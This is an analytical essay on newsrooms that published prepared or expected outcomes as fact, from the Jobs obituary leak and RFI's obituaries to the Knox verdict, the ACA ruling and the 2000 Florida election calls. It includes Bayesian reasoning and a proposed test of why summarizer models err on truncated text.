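Accounts differ on how hard the mistake was to make. The Bloomberg broadcaster Tom Keene recalled in 2012 that the obituary had got out "through walls of security" (quoted in Roush, 2012, *Getting it right vs. getting it wrong*). A former Bloomberg journalist, writing in *Steve Jobs is NOT dead* (Maclean's), thought it was relatively easy, because the system was built for speed and pressing a couple of wrong buttons could send a story instead of saving it. The second account is more convincing because it explains how the release could happen, while Keene doesn't say what the security measures were.

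The blanks worked better than the warning because they kept the opening sentence from giving readers false details about how or when Jobs died. After describing his achievements, the sentence continued "has XXXX. He was TK. Jobs XXXX, TK said XXXXX." (TK is journalists' shorthand for "to come".) The writer had left out the verb, Jobs's age, the quotation and the speaker's name. Laptop Mag's *Choose Your Own Ending* also lists blanks for the place of death, the survivors, and the high and low of Apple's share price. Jobs's date of birth was in the notes, so an editor could work out his age on the day.

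Leaving blanks in prepared copy doesn't prevent every kind of harm if the copy is released early. Bloomberg's file for its Steve Jobs obituary also listed people to call for comment, including Bill Gates and Al Gore, with contact details that iClarified removed before reprinting it. Some clients may have seen only that Bloomberg was running an obituary of Jobs, which would have been enough to alarm them.

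In its retraction, Bloomberg referred to "an incomplete story referencing Apple Inc." and said the item "was never meant for publication". It didn't mention Jobs or an obituary, so clients who had glimpsed the story could not tell from the retraction that Jobs was alive. Business Standard credits the quick withdrawal with preventing any effect on Apple's shares. But regular trading in New York had ended 27 minutes before the release, so the share price is poor evidence that the retraction worked.

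A Bloomberg spokeswoman dismissed talk of firings as "nonsense" and said "We stand behind our employees", according to Talking Biz News' *Bloomberg says it will stand by journalist in obit snafu*. Bloomberg doesn't appear to have announced any change to how it stores or releases obituaries.

### A hundred obituaries at once

Radio France Internationale (RFI), a French public station that broadcasts worldwide, published about a hundred obituaries on 16 November 2020, including those of Queen Elizabeth II, Pelé, Clint Eastwood and Jimmy Carter. RFI was moving its website to a new content management system, the software journalists use to write, store and publish articles. The Daily Mail's *French radio station blames 'technical problems' after publishing obituaries for celebrities* (2020) quotes RFI's explanation that draft articles had gone out "without any editorial intervention".

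A draft in such a system is usually an ordinary article with a setting that keeps it off the public site. If the new software loses that setting or reads it differently, the draft is published. RFI didn't give this much detail, so the explanation is a guess, but it would account for the number of obituaries released. The Fix's *Radio France International kills off dozens of global celebrities, world leaders* (2020) notes that releasing close to a hundred at once is much rarer than releasing one. A migration fault can expose every article that relied on the same setting, while an editor who presses the wrong button usually exposes only one.

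The obituaries then spread to Google, Yahoo, MSN and Flipboard, which carried RFI's articles. The Times reported that some of these platforms had picked up the obituaries automatically. Many contained signs that would have stopped a person from publishing them, such as the note "REREAD 30/07" in one headline and "LAST UPDATED in JULY 2019" in another. The automatic feeds copied these notes with the rest of the text. Discerning readers soon realized that something was wrong.

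RFI apologized and said it was removing the obituaries from its own site and its partners' platforms, according to Euronews' *French radio station publishes obituaries of people still alive after 'major bug'* (2020). HuffPost Canada (2020) reported that the obituaries still appeared in Google's search results several hours after RFI deleted them.

RFI also announced an internal investigation into the causes. It does not seem to have published the findings or said what it changed.

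### Facts left blank and facts made up

RFI's blanks were less thorough than Bloomberg's. One obituary began "Ali Khamenei, supreme leader of the Islamic Republic of Iran, died on XXXXX". The date and his age were missing, but the word "died" was already there. A program that shortens text for automated summaries could easily drop the row of Xs and keep the verb, leaving a plain announcement of a death. Bloomberg's sentence would not announce anything if its placeholders were dropped.

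RFI's drafts about the Queen went further and described announcements that nobody had made. One left the cause of death as three dots but stated that Buckingham Palace had "officially announced" the death, according to the Guardian's translation in JOE's *We offer our apologies to the people concerned*. In the version quoted by the Daily Mail, a member of the British Court announced it from St James's Palace. The writers didn't think of these details as facts they would have to observe, probably because they were reasonable guesses about royal procedure.

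A third passage said that the Queen had caught the coronavirus and "did not survive the pulmonary complications". HuffPost Canada took this to mean that the reporter had assumed she would die of Covid-19. ED Times describes it instead as an alternative opening, for use only if she did. ED Times is not a strong source, but its reading is more plausible, since another draft left the cause open. The passage also gave her age as 93, which was out of date by November. She had turned 94 in April, so the writer probably produced the passage in the first weeks of the pandemic.

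An alternative opening is harmless as long as everyone knows what it is, but a reader can't tell it from a report once it appears on a website by itself.

In April 2005, Detroit Free Press sports columnist Mitch Albom wrote as fact that two former Michigan State University basketball players had attended a game that had not yet been played. The players, Mateen Cleaves and Jason Richardson, had both told him in interviews that they would watch their old team in the college championship's Final Four on Saturday 2 April. Albom had to file on Friday for a Sunday section that the paper printed several hours before the game. He wrote that the players "sat in the stands, in their MSU clothing", as quoted in Reason's *Tuesdays With Sorry*, but neither of them went.

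Of all the newspaper cases here, this one is closest to a model reporting an expected outcome as observed. Albom had good evidence that the players planned to attend, and he wrote that they had. Suppose each player keeps such a plan nine times in ten, independently of the other. Both will then turn up 81% of the time, and the column will be wrong about one time in five. Each added detail, such as their clothes, makes the scene sound more like something the writer saw but lowers the chance that the whole description is true.

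Not everyone thought the error mattered. *The Mitch Albom Scandal*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, was subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing", and Albom himself wrote that the players' attendance was "hardly the thrust" of a column about nostalgia. The post also quotes the sportswriter John Feinstein, who understood how Albom "got trapped" but compared the column to declaring a baseball team the winner because it leads 8–2 in the seventh inning. Feinstein is right, because an error in a minor detail may do less harm but still reports something nobody saw happen. The Free Press's public editor, John X. Miller, said that the paper's editors regarded it as "a fabrication", according to *Some interesting pull quotes from a Michael Hirsley piece* (2005).

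In *I OWE YOU AN APOLOGY FOR SUNDAY'S COLUMN*, Albom (2005) conceded that "planning to be somewhere is not the same as being there". He suggested that he should have written what the players would have done "if Mateen and Jason stuck to their plans", and admitted that this would have read oddly. He could more simply have written "Both told me they were going", which was true on Friday and would still have been true on Sunday whether or not they went.

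His editors could have caught the mistake from the dates alone, without calling either player, because a column filed on Friday can't report what somebody did on Saturday. The sports editor, Gene Myers, said he had "no clue how I missed it". Journal-isms' *Albom Investigation Begins* records that two syndicates had also distributed the column to other outlets, and that both apologized.

The Free Press responded more fully than Bloomberg or RFI did, at least in public. It assigned five reporters and an editor to investigate, and they reviewed more than 600 of Albom's columns. Fox News' *Audit exposes problems in Albom columns* reports that they found no pattern of inaccuracies, but did find that he sometimes used quotations from other news outlets without credit. The paper disciplined Albom and four other employees, without saying how. It also announced three changes:

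- Staff would check the facts in randomly chosen articles after publication.
- The paper would write to people whom it had quoted or written about and ask whether the articles were accurate.
- Stories would carry a line crediting material from other staff or from wire services.

None of the three changes would have stopped the next columnist from writing on a Friday about a Saturday game as if it had already happened. The credit lines deal only with the quotations that the review turned up. The letters would probably have exposed the false column, since Cleaves and Richardson knew where they had been on Saturday, and the random checks probably would have too, but only after readers had seen it. A rule against writing about future events in the past tense would have prevented the problem, but it was not among the reported measures, perhaps because everyone at the paper thought it too obvious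 to write down.

### The Yankees' defeat

The New York Post had two texts ready on the night of 16 October 2003, when the New York Yankees played the Boston Red Sox in the deciding game of their championship series. The Yankees trailed, recovered and won 6–5 in the 11th inning. Early editions of the next day's Post carried an editorial lamenting that the Yankees "couldn't get the job done" and saying that the season had "ended last night" (Barra, 2003, *Yankee Town, Red Sox Press*).

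The paper's editor in chief, Col Allan, blamed a production error. In an Associated Press story preserved in crewsor's forum post *Yanks Lose* (2003), he said the Post had written an editorial for each result, and that "the wrong button was struck" when staff sent the pages to the printing plant. Later editions carried the correct editorial.

Carlson, in *No runs, no hits, but tons of errors*, didn't believe that explanation. He thought someone had guessed the result and let the presses roll while Boston was ahead. As with the Littler alert, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because Boston had been leading late in the game and either a slip or a guess would have put a Yankees defeat in the paper. Carlson offers no inside evidence, and his column gets the date of another famous newspaper error wrong. But Allan's quoted statement leaves open whether the game was over when the pages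 went to the plant, which is the most useful fact for deciding between the two.

A similar error the next year makes Allan's account easier to believe. In June 2004 the Tampa Tribune printed an editorial regretting that the Tampa Bay Lightning had lost ice hockey's Stanley Cup, although they had won it the night before. The editorial page editor, Rosemary Goudreau, told Sports Business Daily that staff had known the result, put the correct editorial on the page and deleted the other, and that she didn't know how the wrong one still appeared in every copy (*Tampa Tribune Runs Wrong Version Of Lightning Editorial*, 2004). If her account is right, expectation did not cause the Tribune's error. In her apology, reprinted in the blog post *Lightning Lose??!* (2004), she promised only that the paper was "checking our systems".

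Carlson argues more convincingly that one of the Post's two prepared texts should have said that the game was still going on, with the Yankees behind. If the deadline comes before the game ends, an editor who has only a victory text and a defeat text has nothing true to print. A text without a result lets the editor avoid declaring a winner, and it stays accurate whichever team wins.

The Post doesn't appear to have announced any change after the Yankees editorial. In May 2012 another of its early editions got an ice hockey result wrong. The New York Rangers had lost to the Washington Capitals the night before, and Silverman (2012), who writes about press errors, thought the subheading, story and photograph on the page looked like placeholders.

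## The wrong version published on partial evidence

Mail Online, the website of the Daily Mail, also had two versions of a story ready on 3 October 2011, when an appeal court in Perugia, Italy, ruled on Amanda Knox's murder conviction. It published the wrong one. Whoever released it had some evidence for it, because the judge had just found Knox guilty of a charge other than murder.

In December 2009 a court had convicted Knox, an American student, and her former boyfriend, Raffaele Sollecito, of murdering her British flatmate, Meredith Kercher. Knox had also accused an innocent man, Patrick Lumumba, who owned the bar where she worked, so the appeal court had a slander charge to decide as well. The judge read that part first. According to the extracts in Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, the ruling announced a "partial reform" of the 2009 judgment, declared Knox guilty of slander, sentenced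 her to three years, and only then acquitted both defendants of murder. (The slander conviction has had a long life. OPB's *Amanda Knox re-convicted of slander in Italy over accusations in roommate’s murder* (2024) reports that a court in Florence convicted her of it again, and Italy's highest court then made the conviction final, according to Blitz Quotidiano.)

WNYC Studios broadcast the interpreter's first words, "Amanda Knox is guilty of", and the programme's presenter said that someone at the Mail pressed the button at "guilty". The Mail published a story headlined "Guilty: Amanda Knox looks stunned as appeal against murder conviction is rejected". Press Gazette's *Mail Online censured over ‘Amanda Knox guilty’ story* (2011) quotes the story's description of Knox sobbing in her chair while Kercher's family stared straight ahead. The longer passage that Poynter reprinted also describes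 a van taking Knox back to her cell and Sollecito going to a different jail 60 miles away.

Other newsrooms made the same mistake. *Daily Mail criticised over Amanda Knox guilty story* records that the Sun also published a prepared story, Sky News reported a guilty verdict, and the Guardian wrote on its live blog that the appeal had failed. The Guardian had posted while an interpreter was still translating the ruling, and an hour later it apologized for being "too quick to run with our initial understanding of the ruling". Its post had no invented details, so a newsroom could evidently get the verdict wrong without a scene written in advance. The Mail's prepared copy added several paragraphs of false statements to the wrong verdict.

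The Mail said the story was online for 90 seconds. iMediaEthics doubted this in *Daily Mail Apologizes for Amanda Knox Story with Wrong Verdict*, because Seattle Weekly had put it at about half an hour. Both figures could be right, because some readers may have kept receiving a stored copy after the Mail withdrew the original. Martin Clarke, the editor of Mail Online, later told the Leveson inquiry into the British press that when staff withdrew the story they should have "flushed the cache", the store of page copies that helps a site load faster.

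### The ruling on "set and hold" copy

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC), then the newspaper industry's own regulator, upheld complaints about the story that December. Tabloid Watch's *PCC upholds complaint about MailOnline's 'Knox guilty' article* (2011) reprints much of the decision. The PCC did not object to "set and hold" articles as such, since papers are under pressure to inform readers quickly. Its main concern was the courtroom scene. It ruled that describing reactions as if they had happened, when they had not, always breaches the accuracy clause in the editors' code.

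The Mail said in its defence that newspapers normally prepare two stories for a case like this, and that the order of the verdicts had caused confusion in court. Prosecutors had supplied their quotations beforehand, for use if the appeal failed. Italian officials had told the reporter that everyone found guilty of murder is put on suicide watch.

iMediaEthics found it preposterous that reliable sources would comment on an event that never took place. The Mail's account is quite believable, though. Polis (2011), a journalism blog at the London School of Economics, points out that broadcasters routinely prepare alternative versions, often with reactions filmed in advance, and that nearly every other news organization had something similar ready that night. But an advance quotation only shows what a prosecutor expected to say. "Prosecutors said before the ruling that a conviction would be justice"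 would have been accurate, in the same way that Albom could have written that the two players told him they were going. And nobody can have supplied the sobbing in advance.

The Mail disciplined the person responsible and changed its rules so that set-and-hold stories would contain only the basic verdict and factual background, with no colour or quotations based on possible outcomes. The PCC's director, Stephen Abell, said the changes "should stop this happening in future", according to InPublishing's *PCC upholds complaint against MailOnline*. Mail Online also had to publish the decision, with a link on its homepage for 24 hours, but faced no other penalty.

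Abell was too optimistic. Removing the invented scene is an improvement, but the Mail got the basic verdict wrong, and the new rule still lets staff write that in advance. Under it, the site could still have published a short, sober report that night saying Knox had lost her appeal. To prevent that, the paper needed a rule that neither version goes out until someone has heard the decision on the murder charge. Clarke came close to such a rule when he told the inquiry that the prepared article should not have gone out at the same moment as the verdict, but the changes the Mail reported to the PCC cover only what goes into the copy.

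Preparing two versions of the story also left some outcomes uncovered, because the court could do more than accept or reject the appeal. Before the verdict, The Daily Beast (2011) explained that the judge could clear Knox of only part of her conviction, rule differently on Sollecito, or cut the sentence without clearing her of anything, and that it would take a few minutes to decipher what he said. Someone who has only two texts and hears the first half of a mixed ruling has to decide which text it resembles.

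### What "guilty" was evidence of

It's hard to say which verdict journalists expected in Amanda Knox's murder appeal. The Daily Beast's *Amanda Knox Verdict* (2011), written in Perugia on the eve of the ruling, reports a general sense that Knox would walk free, but adds that this may only have been media speculation. Italians mostly seem to have thought her guilty. In a poll of Sky Italia viewers, 27% believed Knox and her co-defendant were innocent, according to a Guardian report reprinted in smithforensic's *Amanda Knox; Day of Reckoning Looms as Appeal Resumes Tomorrow* (2011).

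According to the same report, many illegal bookmakers were too unsure to take bets. Others offered odds of 2 to 1 for a conviction, 2 to 1 for an acquittal and evens for a reduced sentence. With the bookmakers' built-in profit removed, those odds imply chances of about 29%, 29% and 43%. A reduced sentence would presumably have left Knox guilty of murder, so the bookmakers leaned towards guilt while the visiting press leaned the other way. It would be odd if such divided expectations had misled four newsrooms in the same direction.

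A more specific expectation, about the order of the verdicts, probably did more damage. On the day of the ruling, The World (2011) passed on guidance from the television station KIRO that the court would read the murder verdict first. Anyone who believed this would have taken the first "guilty" as the murder verdict. According to the same guidance, "partial reform" would mean a longer or shorter sentence, so even the opening words of the ruling would have sounded like a conviction.

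Because the court read the slander verdict first, hearing "guilty" was very weak evidence of a murder conviction. Suppose the odds on the murder charge were even, and the court had a 90% chance of convicting Knox of slander whichever way it decided the murder charge. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay even. The newsrooms could make this mistake without a strong prior, just by attaching the word to the wrong charge.

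Clarke blamed a translation problem, according to the BBC's *Mail Online editor Martin Clarke on Amanda Knox mistake*. That fits the Guardian's explanation, and haste made the mistake worse, because the acquittal followed within moments. The best evidence against this reading would be a case with the verdicts reversed. If the judge had first cleared Knox of slander and then upheld the murder conviction, a newsroom in a hurry would have published "not guilty", while one expecting a conviction would have been more likely to wait. The Mail's own records could also help, for instance if they showed whether its acquittal story was as complete as its guilty story. The paper held an internal inquiry but doesn't appear to have published anything that detailed.

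### The second page and the third

Almost nine months later, two American television networks made a similar mistake with a printed document in front of them. On 28 June 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. The main dispute was over the individual mandate, which required nearly all Americans to have health insurance. The government had argued that the mandate fell under the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states, and alternatively that the charge for going without insurance was a tax. The Court rejected the first argument but accepted the second, so the mandate survived.

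Tom Goldstein, who ran SCOTUSblog's live coverage, interviewed the people involved and reconstructed the morning almost second by second in *We're getting wildly differing assessments*. At 10:06:40 Chief Justice John Roberts began announcing the decision in the courtroom, and staff in the press room downstairs handed out paper copies. The Court's website failed under heavy traffic, so for about half an hour almost everyone outside the building depended on the press.

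Producers for CNN and Fox picked up their phones and scanned the syllabus, the summary at the front of the opinion. Near the bottom of page 2 they read that the mandate was "not a valid exercise of Congress's power under the Commerce Clause". They were right to think this important, since lawyers and commentators had spent months on the Commerce Clause and had given the tax argument much less attention. CNN's producer correctly told his colleagues that the mandate had failed on this ground, but added, incorrectly, that it therefore "looks like" the Court had struck it down. When the control room asked whether it could report that, he paused and said yes. Fox's producer answered "100%" when his control room asked him to confirm.

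The tax ruling was two-thirds of the way down page 3. Bloomberg had three experienced court reporters on the story, and they turned the page before sending anything. The times below come from SCOTUSblog, except those of CNN's two emails, which Poynter (2012) gives to the nearest minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:06:40 | Roberts begins to announce the decision |
| 10:07:20 | CNN's reporter says that the Court appears to have struck down the mandate |
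| 10:07:32 | Bloomberg reports that the Court has upheld the law |
| 10:07:39 | Fox puts up a banner calling the mandate unconstitutional |
| 10:07:44 | CNN puts up a banner saying the Court "kills" the mandate |
| 10:09 | CNN's email alert repeats the error |
| 10:09:02 | A Fox anchor tells viewers that SCOTUSblog is reporting the opposite |
| 10:11:03 | CNN takes down its banner |
| 10:15:29 | CNN reports on air that the Court has upheld the entire law |
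| 10:18 | CNN emails a correction |

Bloomberg read the next page before sending its alert, and the alert still appeared seven seconds before Fox's banner and twelve seconds before CNN's.

CNN's producer reached the tax ruling a couple of seconds after giving his approval, and said "Wait, wait" into both phones. By then the reporter on the courthouse steps was putting her phone down to go on air, which cut her off from the only colleague with a copy of the opinion. She told viewers that this was a first reading, but the banner, tweets and email included no such hedge. CNN had connected its web and social media staff directly to the producer's call so that they could publish at once, but they had no plan for retracting a report. The doubt in "looks like" was lost in a single step, much as hedges were when Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model retell an article.

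Executives at CNN and Fox were also reassured by seeing the other network's banner on their monitors. But the second banner added little evidence, because both producers had drawn the same conclusion from the same sentence. The networks could have checked the news wires, where Reuters, the Associated Press and Dow Jones had quickly followed Bloomberg with the correct result, but they weren't watching them. The Huffington Post's social media staff copied CNN's report without naming CNN. Obama, who was watching both networks, thought for several minutes that he had lost, until his counsel walked in at about 10:13 with two thumbs up.

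### What the networks changed

Fox corrected its viewers' impression sooner than CNN did. One of its anchors, Megyn Kelly, was following SCOTUSblog on a computer and interrupted the coverage to say that the blog contradicted Fox's own reporter. CNN spent several minutes talking about confusion and conflicting reports, partly because it feared having to reverse itself twice, as broadcasters had done on the night of the 2000 presidential election. By 10:12, however, the only reports supporting CNN's account were its own and those that had copied it.

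CNN made a new error in its emailed correction. It said the Court had backed "all parts" of the law, but the Court had limited the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Later that day CNN admitted in a statement that it had wrongly reported the mandate's defeat, and said it regretted that it "didn't wait to report out the full and complete opinion". Fox maintained that it had "reported the facts, as they came in". Beaujon (2012), who printed both statements, rightly objected that Fox was presenting its interpretation as a fact, since the producer had only inferred the mandate's defeat from a ruling on the Commerce Clause.

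CNN also promised a review. In a memo quoted in Mediaite's *CNN Launches Internal Review After SCOTUS Ruling Mistake*, its Washington bureau chief, Sam Feist, wrote that the network had failed its own standard that "it's better to be right than to be first". iMediaEthics noticed that CNN was slower than usual to report the death of the actor Andy Griffith a few days later, which suggests caution but doesn't show that its procedures had changed. Poynter's *The questions we wish CNN and FOX would answer* asked how many pages each network's reader had read, how the networks had planned to handle a complicated ruling, and which editorial procedures would change. Goldstein's account answers the first question quite well and mentions that both networks were taking steps to avoid a repeat, but neither network seems to have told the public what those steps were.

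### Expectation or haste

This time the networks' error matched a clear expected outcome. In a survey of experts published by KFF (2012), the average estimated chance that the Court would find the mandate unconstitutional rose from 35% in March to 57% in June. On Intrade, a website where people bet on events, the figure rose from under 40% to over 60% after the Court heard arguments, then slipped to 58%, according to KFF Health News' *These Health Law Bets Aren’t A Figure Of Speech*. Scientific American's *Care to Wager on the Supreme Court's ACA Ruling?* reports that it was 74.4% at another point before the ruling.

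Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Take the 58% figure, so that the odds against the mandate are about 1.4 to 1. A Court that was going to strike it down would almost certainly reject the Commerce Clause argument. Suppose a Court that was going to uphold it would reject that argument one time in five and rely on the tax instead. Page 2 then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the odds become

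$$\frac{0.58}{0.42} \times \frac{1}{0.2} \approx 6.9$$

to 1, or a probability of 87% that the mandate had fallen. Someone who began with no expectation either way would have reached 83%. The widespread pessimism about the mandate therefore adds only four percentage points.

The one-in-five figure is invented, but it matters much more than the 58%. A producer who had forgotten the tax argument would in effect set it at zero, and after reading page 2 could honestly answer "100%" when asked how sure they were that the mandate was gone. The harmful expectation, as in Perugia, was about how the ruling would be organized. In Perugia it was that the first charge was murder, and here it was that the first argument would decide the case.

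Several people who heard or read the ruling as it came out also provide something close to a natural experiment, because they made the same mistake despite having different hopes. Donald Verrilli, the government's lawyer, sat in the courtroom almost certain that he had lost, and Roberts took six more minutes to reach the part where the government won. On the courthouse steps, a lawyer from the other side who was working as an analyst for CBS read the opinion for 25 seconds and said "the mandate is invalid". Twelve seconds later he too said "wait, wait". CNN's legal expert, Jeffrey Toobin, was listening in court and thought it "looked for all the world" as if Roberts was going to strike down the law.

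CNN's producer also changed his mind almost as soon as he saw page 3. He was unsure at first how the two rulings fitted together, but he didn't explain the second one away. If he had held an expectation strong enough to override the evidence, he should have been slower to change his mind.

Haste seems to have been the main cause of the error. Bauder (2012), the Associated Press's television writer, took the same view on the day of the ruling in *News Outlets Don't All Get Ruling Right*. Poynter (2012) made the argument more pointedly the next day, blaming "process journalism", the practice of publishing what one has and correcting it as one learns more. But Bloomberg's reporters were in just as much of a hurry, taking only 52 seconds, and they got the ruling right because they read further before publishing.

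Goldstein's success is a little harder to interpret. The day before, he had warned his team that the government might lose under the Commerce Clause and then win on another ground, and he let nothing be published until he agreed with it. He read the first sentence of every paragraph in the section on the tax, and two colleagues agreed with his conclusion. But he had also published a prediction that the mandate would survive, so his expectation favored the right answer, and a ruling that went against his forecast would be a fairer test of his method.

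### A summarizer that stops reading early

Software sometimes passes a model only the first part of a long document, because the model has a length limit or longer texts cost more to process. If it had cut the syllabus off after page 2, the summarizer would have had the same evidence as the two producers when they spoke. "Court rejects Commerce Clause defence of health mandate" would have been a good summary of those pages, and it would have stayed true whatever came next. "Court strikes down health mandate" goes further and infers the ruling, as CNN's producer did. The shorter a summary has to be, the more appealing the second headline becomes, since few people reading a phone notification care about the Commerce Clause.

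A program that summarizes live captions would have a similar problem with the Knox verdict. If it ran when the interpreter had only said "Amanda Knox is guilty of", the most probable next word would presumably be "murder", because most articles about her discussed that charge. The program would then be supplying the expected outcome itself, whereas with the health care ruling it would only have to draw a plausible conclusion from a real sentence.

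The producers had an advantage over such a program because they knew they were holding more pages and kept reading after they had spoken. When software silently removes the end of a document, the model's input may contain no sign that anything is missing, and the model won't correct its summary unless the software runs it again on the full text.

Researchers can distinguish the two causes in software, which nobody could do with CNN. They would write four versions of each ruling or match report, with either the likely or the unlikely result, stated near the beginning or near the end. If a summarizer gets both results wrong when they come late and right when they come early, it isn't reading far enough. If it mostly gets the unlikely result wrong, wherever that appears, expectation is the better explanation. A summarizer that fails only when an unlikely result comes late is probably filling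 in the unread part with what usually happens.

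## Election results announced from forecasts

In November 1948, the Chicago Tribune printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", which is probably the most famous case of a newspaper reporting an expected outcome as the actual one. The Tribune's printers were on strike, and the slower process that replaced them forced the first edition to close hours earlier than usual, when officials had counted few votes. The editors relied on polls that favored Thomas Dewey over President Harry Truman, and on the paper's Washington correspondent, Arthur Sears Henning, who had a good record and also expected Dewey to win. The radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn kept predicting that later returns would put Dewey ahead, even after Truman took an early lead in the national count.

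Truman won, and photographers took pictures of him holding up the paper. Representative John Dingell recalled the scene, remembering the headline as "Dewey Wins", at a February 2001 hearing about a more complicated failure by the American television networks. On the night of 7 November 2000, they had announced a winner in Florida, withdrawn the announcement, announced the other candidate as the winner, and withdrawn that too.

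### How a race call works

A *race call* is a news organization's declaration that a candidate has won, made before the count is complete. In 2000 the networks got their data from Voter News Service (VNS), a company they owned jointly with the Associated Press (AP). VNS supplied exit polls (interviews with people leaving polling places), real votes from a sample of precincts, and the running count from every county. The statistical models started with exit polls and pre-election polls and replaced them with real votes as these came in, according to ABC's statement in *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001), the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing.

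An early count can mislead because the places that report first may not be typical. The models therefore compared the new votes with a past election. In a simplified example, a party wins 53% in the sample precincts. If it did two points better in those precincts than statewide in the past election, the model projects 51% and a win. If the analysts use a different past election, in which the gap was four points, the model projects 49% and a defeat from the same votes.

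The choice of past election is part of the model's prior, as is any assumption about postal votes, which exit polls miss. By Bayes' rule, such assumptions matter most when few votes are in. Late in the night a call is closer to arithmetic. If one of two candidates leads by $L$ votes and $V$ votes remain, the other needs more than this share of them to win:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{L}{2V}$$

With a lead of 10,000 and 100,000 votes left, that is 55%. But $V$ is an estimate, since nobody knows exactly how many people voted until officials finish counting.

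### The call for Gore

Most of Florida's polls closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, and those in the western Panhandle closed an hour later. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) reconstructs what the analysts saw at about 7:50. Officials had counted 237,115 votes, about 4% of the expected total. The exit poll had Al Gore 6.6 points ahead of George W. Bush, and a model that included the first sample precincts had him 5.4 points ahead. VNS's screen displayed the word "Call". NBC had made its call a minute earlier.

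| Organization | Called Florida for Gore | Withdrew it | Called Florida for Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC | 7:49 p.m. | 10:16 p.m. | 2:17 a.m. |
| CBS | 7:50 p.m. | 9:54 p.m. | 2:17 a.m. |
| Fox | 7:52 p.m. | before 10:16 p.m. | 2:16 a.m. |
| AP | 7:53 p.m. | 9:59 p.m. | never |
| CNN | 7:55 p.m. | before 10:16 p.m. | 2:18 a.m. |
| ABC | 8:02 p.m. | about 10 p.m. | 2:20 a.m. |

According to a table that the AP gave to Congress, its own count at 7:53 had Bush ahead by 8,605 votes. Calling the state for Gore at that moment meant relying almost entirely on a forecast, which wasn't absurd, because the models are designed to correct for which places report first.

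Several things had gone wrong with that forecast. The exit poll overstated Gore's lead. VNS checked the poll against real votes from the same precincts, but the first few precincts to report were unusual and made it look as if the poll had understated his lead. More people had voted by absentee ballot than VNS assumed, and they favoured Bush slightly more than it had predicted. VNS's software also compared the race with the 1998 election for governor instead of the 1996 presidential election. VNS's director, Ted Savaglio, told the committee that no single factor would have caused the error, but that using the 1996 comparison would have prevented the call.

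The AP's editors had followed the pre-election polls and correctly expected a very close race, so they distrusted the exit poll and held back until the sample precincts seemed to confirm it. That expectation could have helped them, but they were misled by assumptions inside the models that were harder to notice than a belief about who would win.

The models also made the forecast look too certain. VNS required a "critical value" of at least 2.6 for a call, and Gore's was 3.2. VNS put its certainty at more than 99.5%, which suggests that the critical value is the lead divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). If so, the model's standard error was about 1.7 points. Christopher Achen, a political scientist advising ABC, put Gore's chances closer to 85%, which would imply a standard error of about five points on the same lead.

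Achen had spent days studying the 1996 New Hampshire Senate race, which the networks had called wrongly from exit polls. He and two other analysts advised ABC to wait before calling Florida, but by 8 p.m. all its competitors had called the state, and ABC followed. Shepard notes that the advisers could have pressed their case harder, and Achen accepted some of the blame.

The Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a research organization that VNS hired to review its methods, agreed that the screens understated the uncertainty. It also considered the rules for calling a race unsuitable for data that keep arriving. A threshold that allows one error in 200 when analysts check once allows more errors when they check every few minutes and call the race the first time the number is high enough. RTI recommended sequential analysis, which uses statistical methods that account for repeated checks.

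At 9:07 a VNS operator typed an extra digit and gave Gore 43,023 votes in Duval County instead of 4,302. Kenneth Goldstein, another of ABC's advisers, noticed that the county's new figures helped both Gore and the Republican Senate candidate, which made little sense. After VNS removed the error at 9:38, the race looked like a tie.

The Duval error can't have contributed to the call for Gore, because the operator made the mistake more than an hour after the call. Harvard's Shorenstein Center nonetheless partly blames the error for the call in its advice to broadcasters for the 2004 election. The AP's president, Louis Boccardi, told the committee that the error delayed the call's withdrawal, which is more plausible.

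### The call for Bush

The second call came when officials had counted nearly all the votes, so it depended much less on exit polls or past elections. At 2:10 a.m. VNS had Bush ahead by 51,433 votes with 179,713 left to count. By the formula above, Gore needed 64% of those remaining votes. The networks worked with 63%, presumably because they allowed for minor candidates' votes.

Both of VNS's figures were wrong. About twice as many votes remained uncounted as it had estimated, and an error in Volusia County had inflated Bush's lead. A faulty memory card there had given Gore minus 16,000 votes in a precinct where only 219 people had voted. The bad total entered VNS's system at 2:08 and helped push Bush's statewide lead from 29,386 to 51,433 within five minutes. By Shepard's account, county officials had traced the problem at about 1:24, but VNS still used the bad total. A VNS manager was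 supposed to approve any drop that large in a candidate's votes.

With twice as many votes left, Gore needed only 57% of them. If Bush's lead was 30,513, as the AP reported at 2:16, Gore needed 54%. Many of the uncounted votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, two large counties that favoured Democrats. Warren Mitofsky, who analysed the data for CBS and CNN, said afterwards that he would never have made the projection if he had known how many votes were left.

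Gore telephoned Bush to concede, then retracted his concession as Bush's lead shrank. NBC withdrew its call at 4 a.m., and the other networks withdrew theirs at around the same time. The networks had given viewers little warning that a call could be withdrawn. CBS's Dan Rather had told viewers at 7 p.m. that they could take the network's calls "to the bank", and after 2 a.m. he declared that Bush "is the next president of the United States". ABC's review found that its presenters sometimes announced a "projection" and later said that the candidate had "won".

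Bush became president after the Supreme Court ended the legal dispute over the recount, and his official margin in Florida was 537 votes. ABC therefore describes its first projection as mistaken and its second as premature. Like the Littler alert, the second call matched the final result, but the evidence at 2:16 a.m. didn't justify it.

### One supplier behind every call

Five networks agreed at 2:20 a.m., but this was much weaker confirmation than it seemed, because all five were using VNS's numbers. CBS and CNN also used the same two analysts.

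Suppose each call has a one in 200 chance of being wrong. Two networks would both be wrong about once in 40,000 races if their data were independent, but about once in 200 if they shared the same data. A chatbot that retrieved all five networks' reports could easily make the same mistake as the viewer.

The networks ran separate exit polls until 1990, when they combined them, saving each network an estimated $9 million over four years. Philip Meyer, a journalism professor, warned in 1991 that if the shared operation made a mistake, no other exit poll would reveal it. He thought the networks' embarrassing disagreements in 1988 had been useful because they reminded people how delicate exit polls are.

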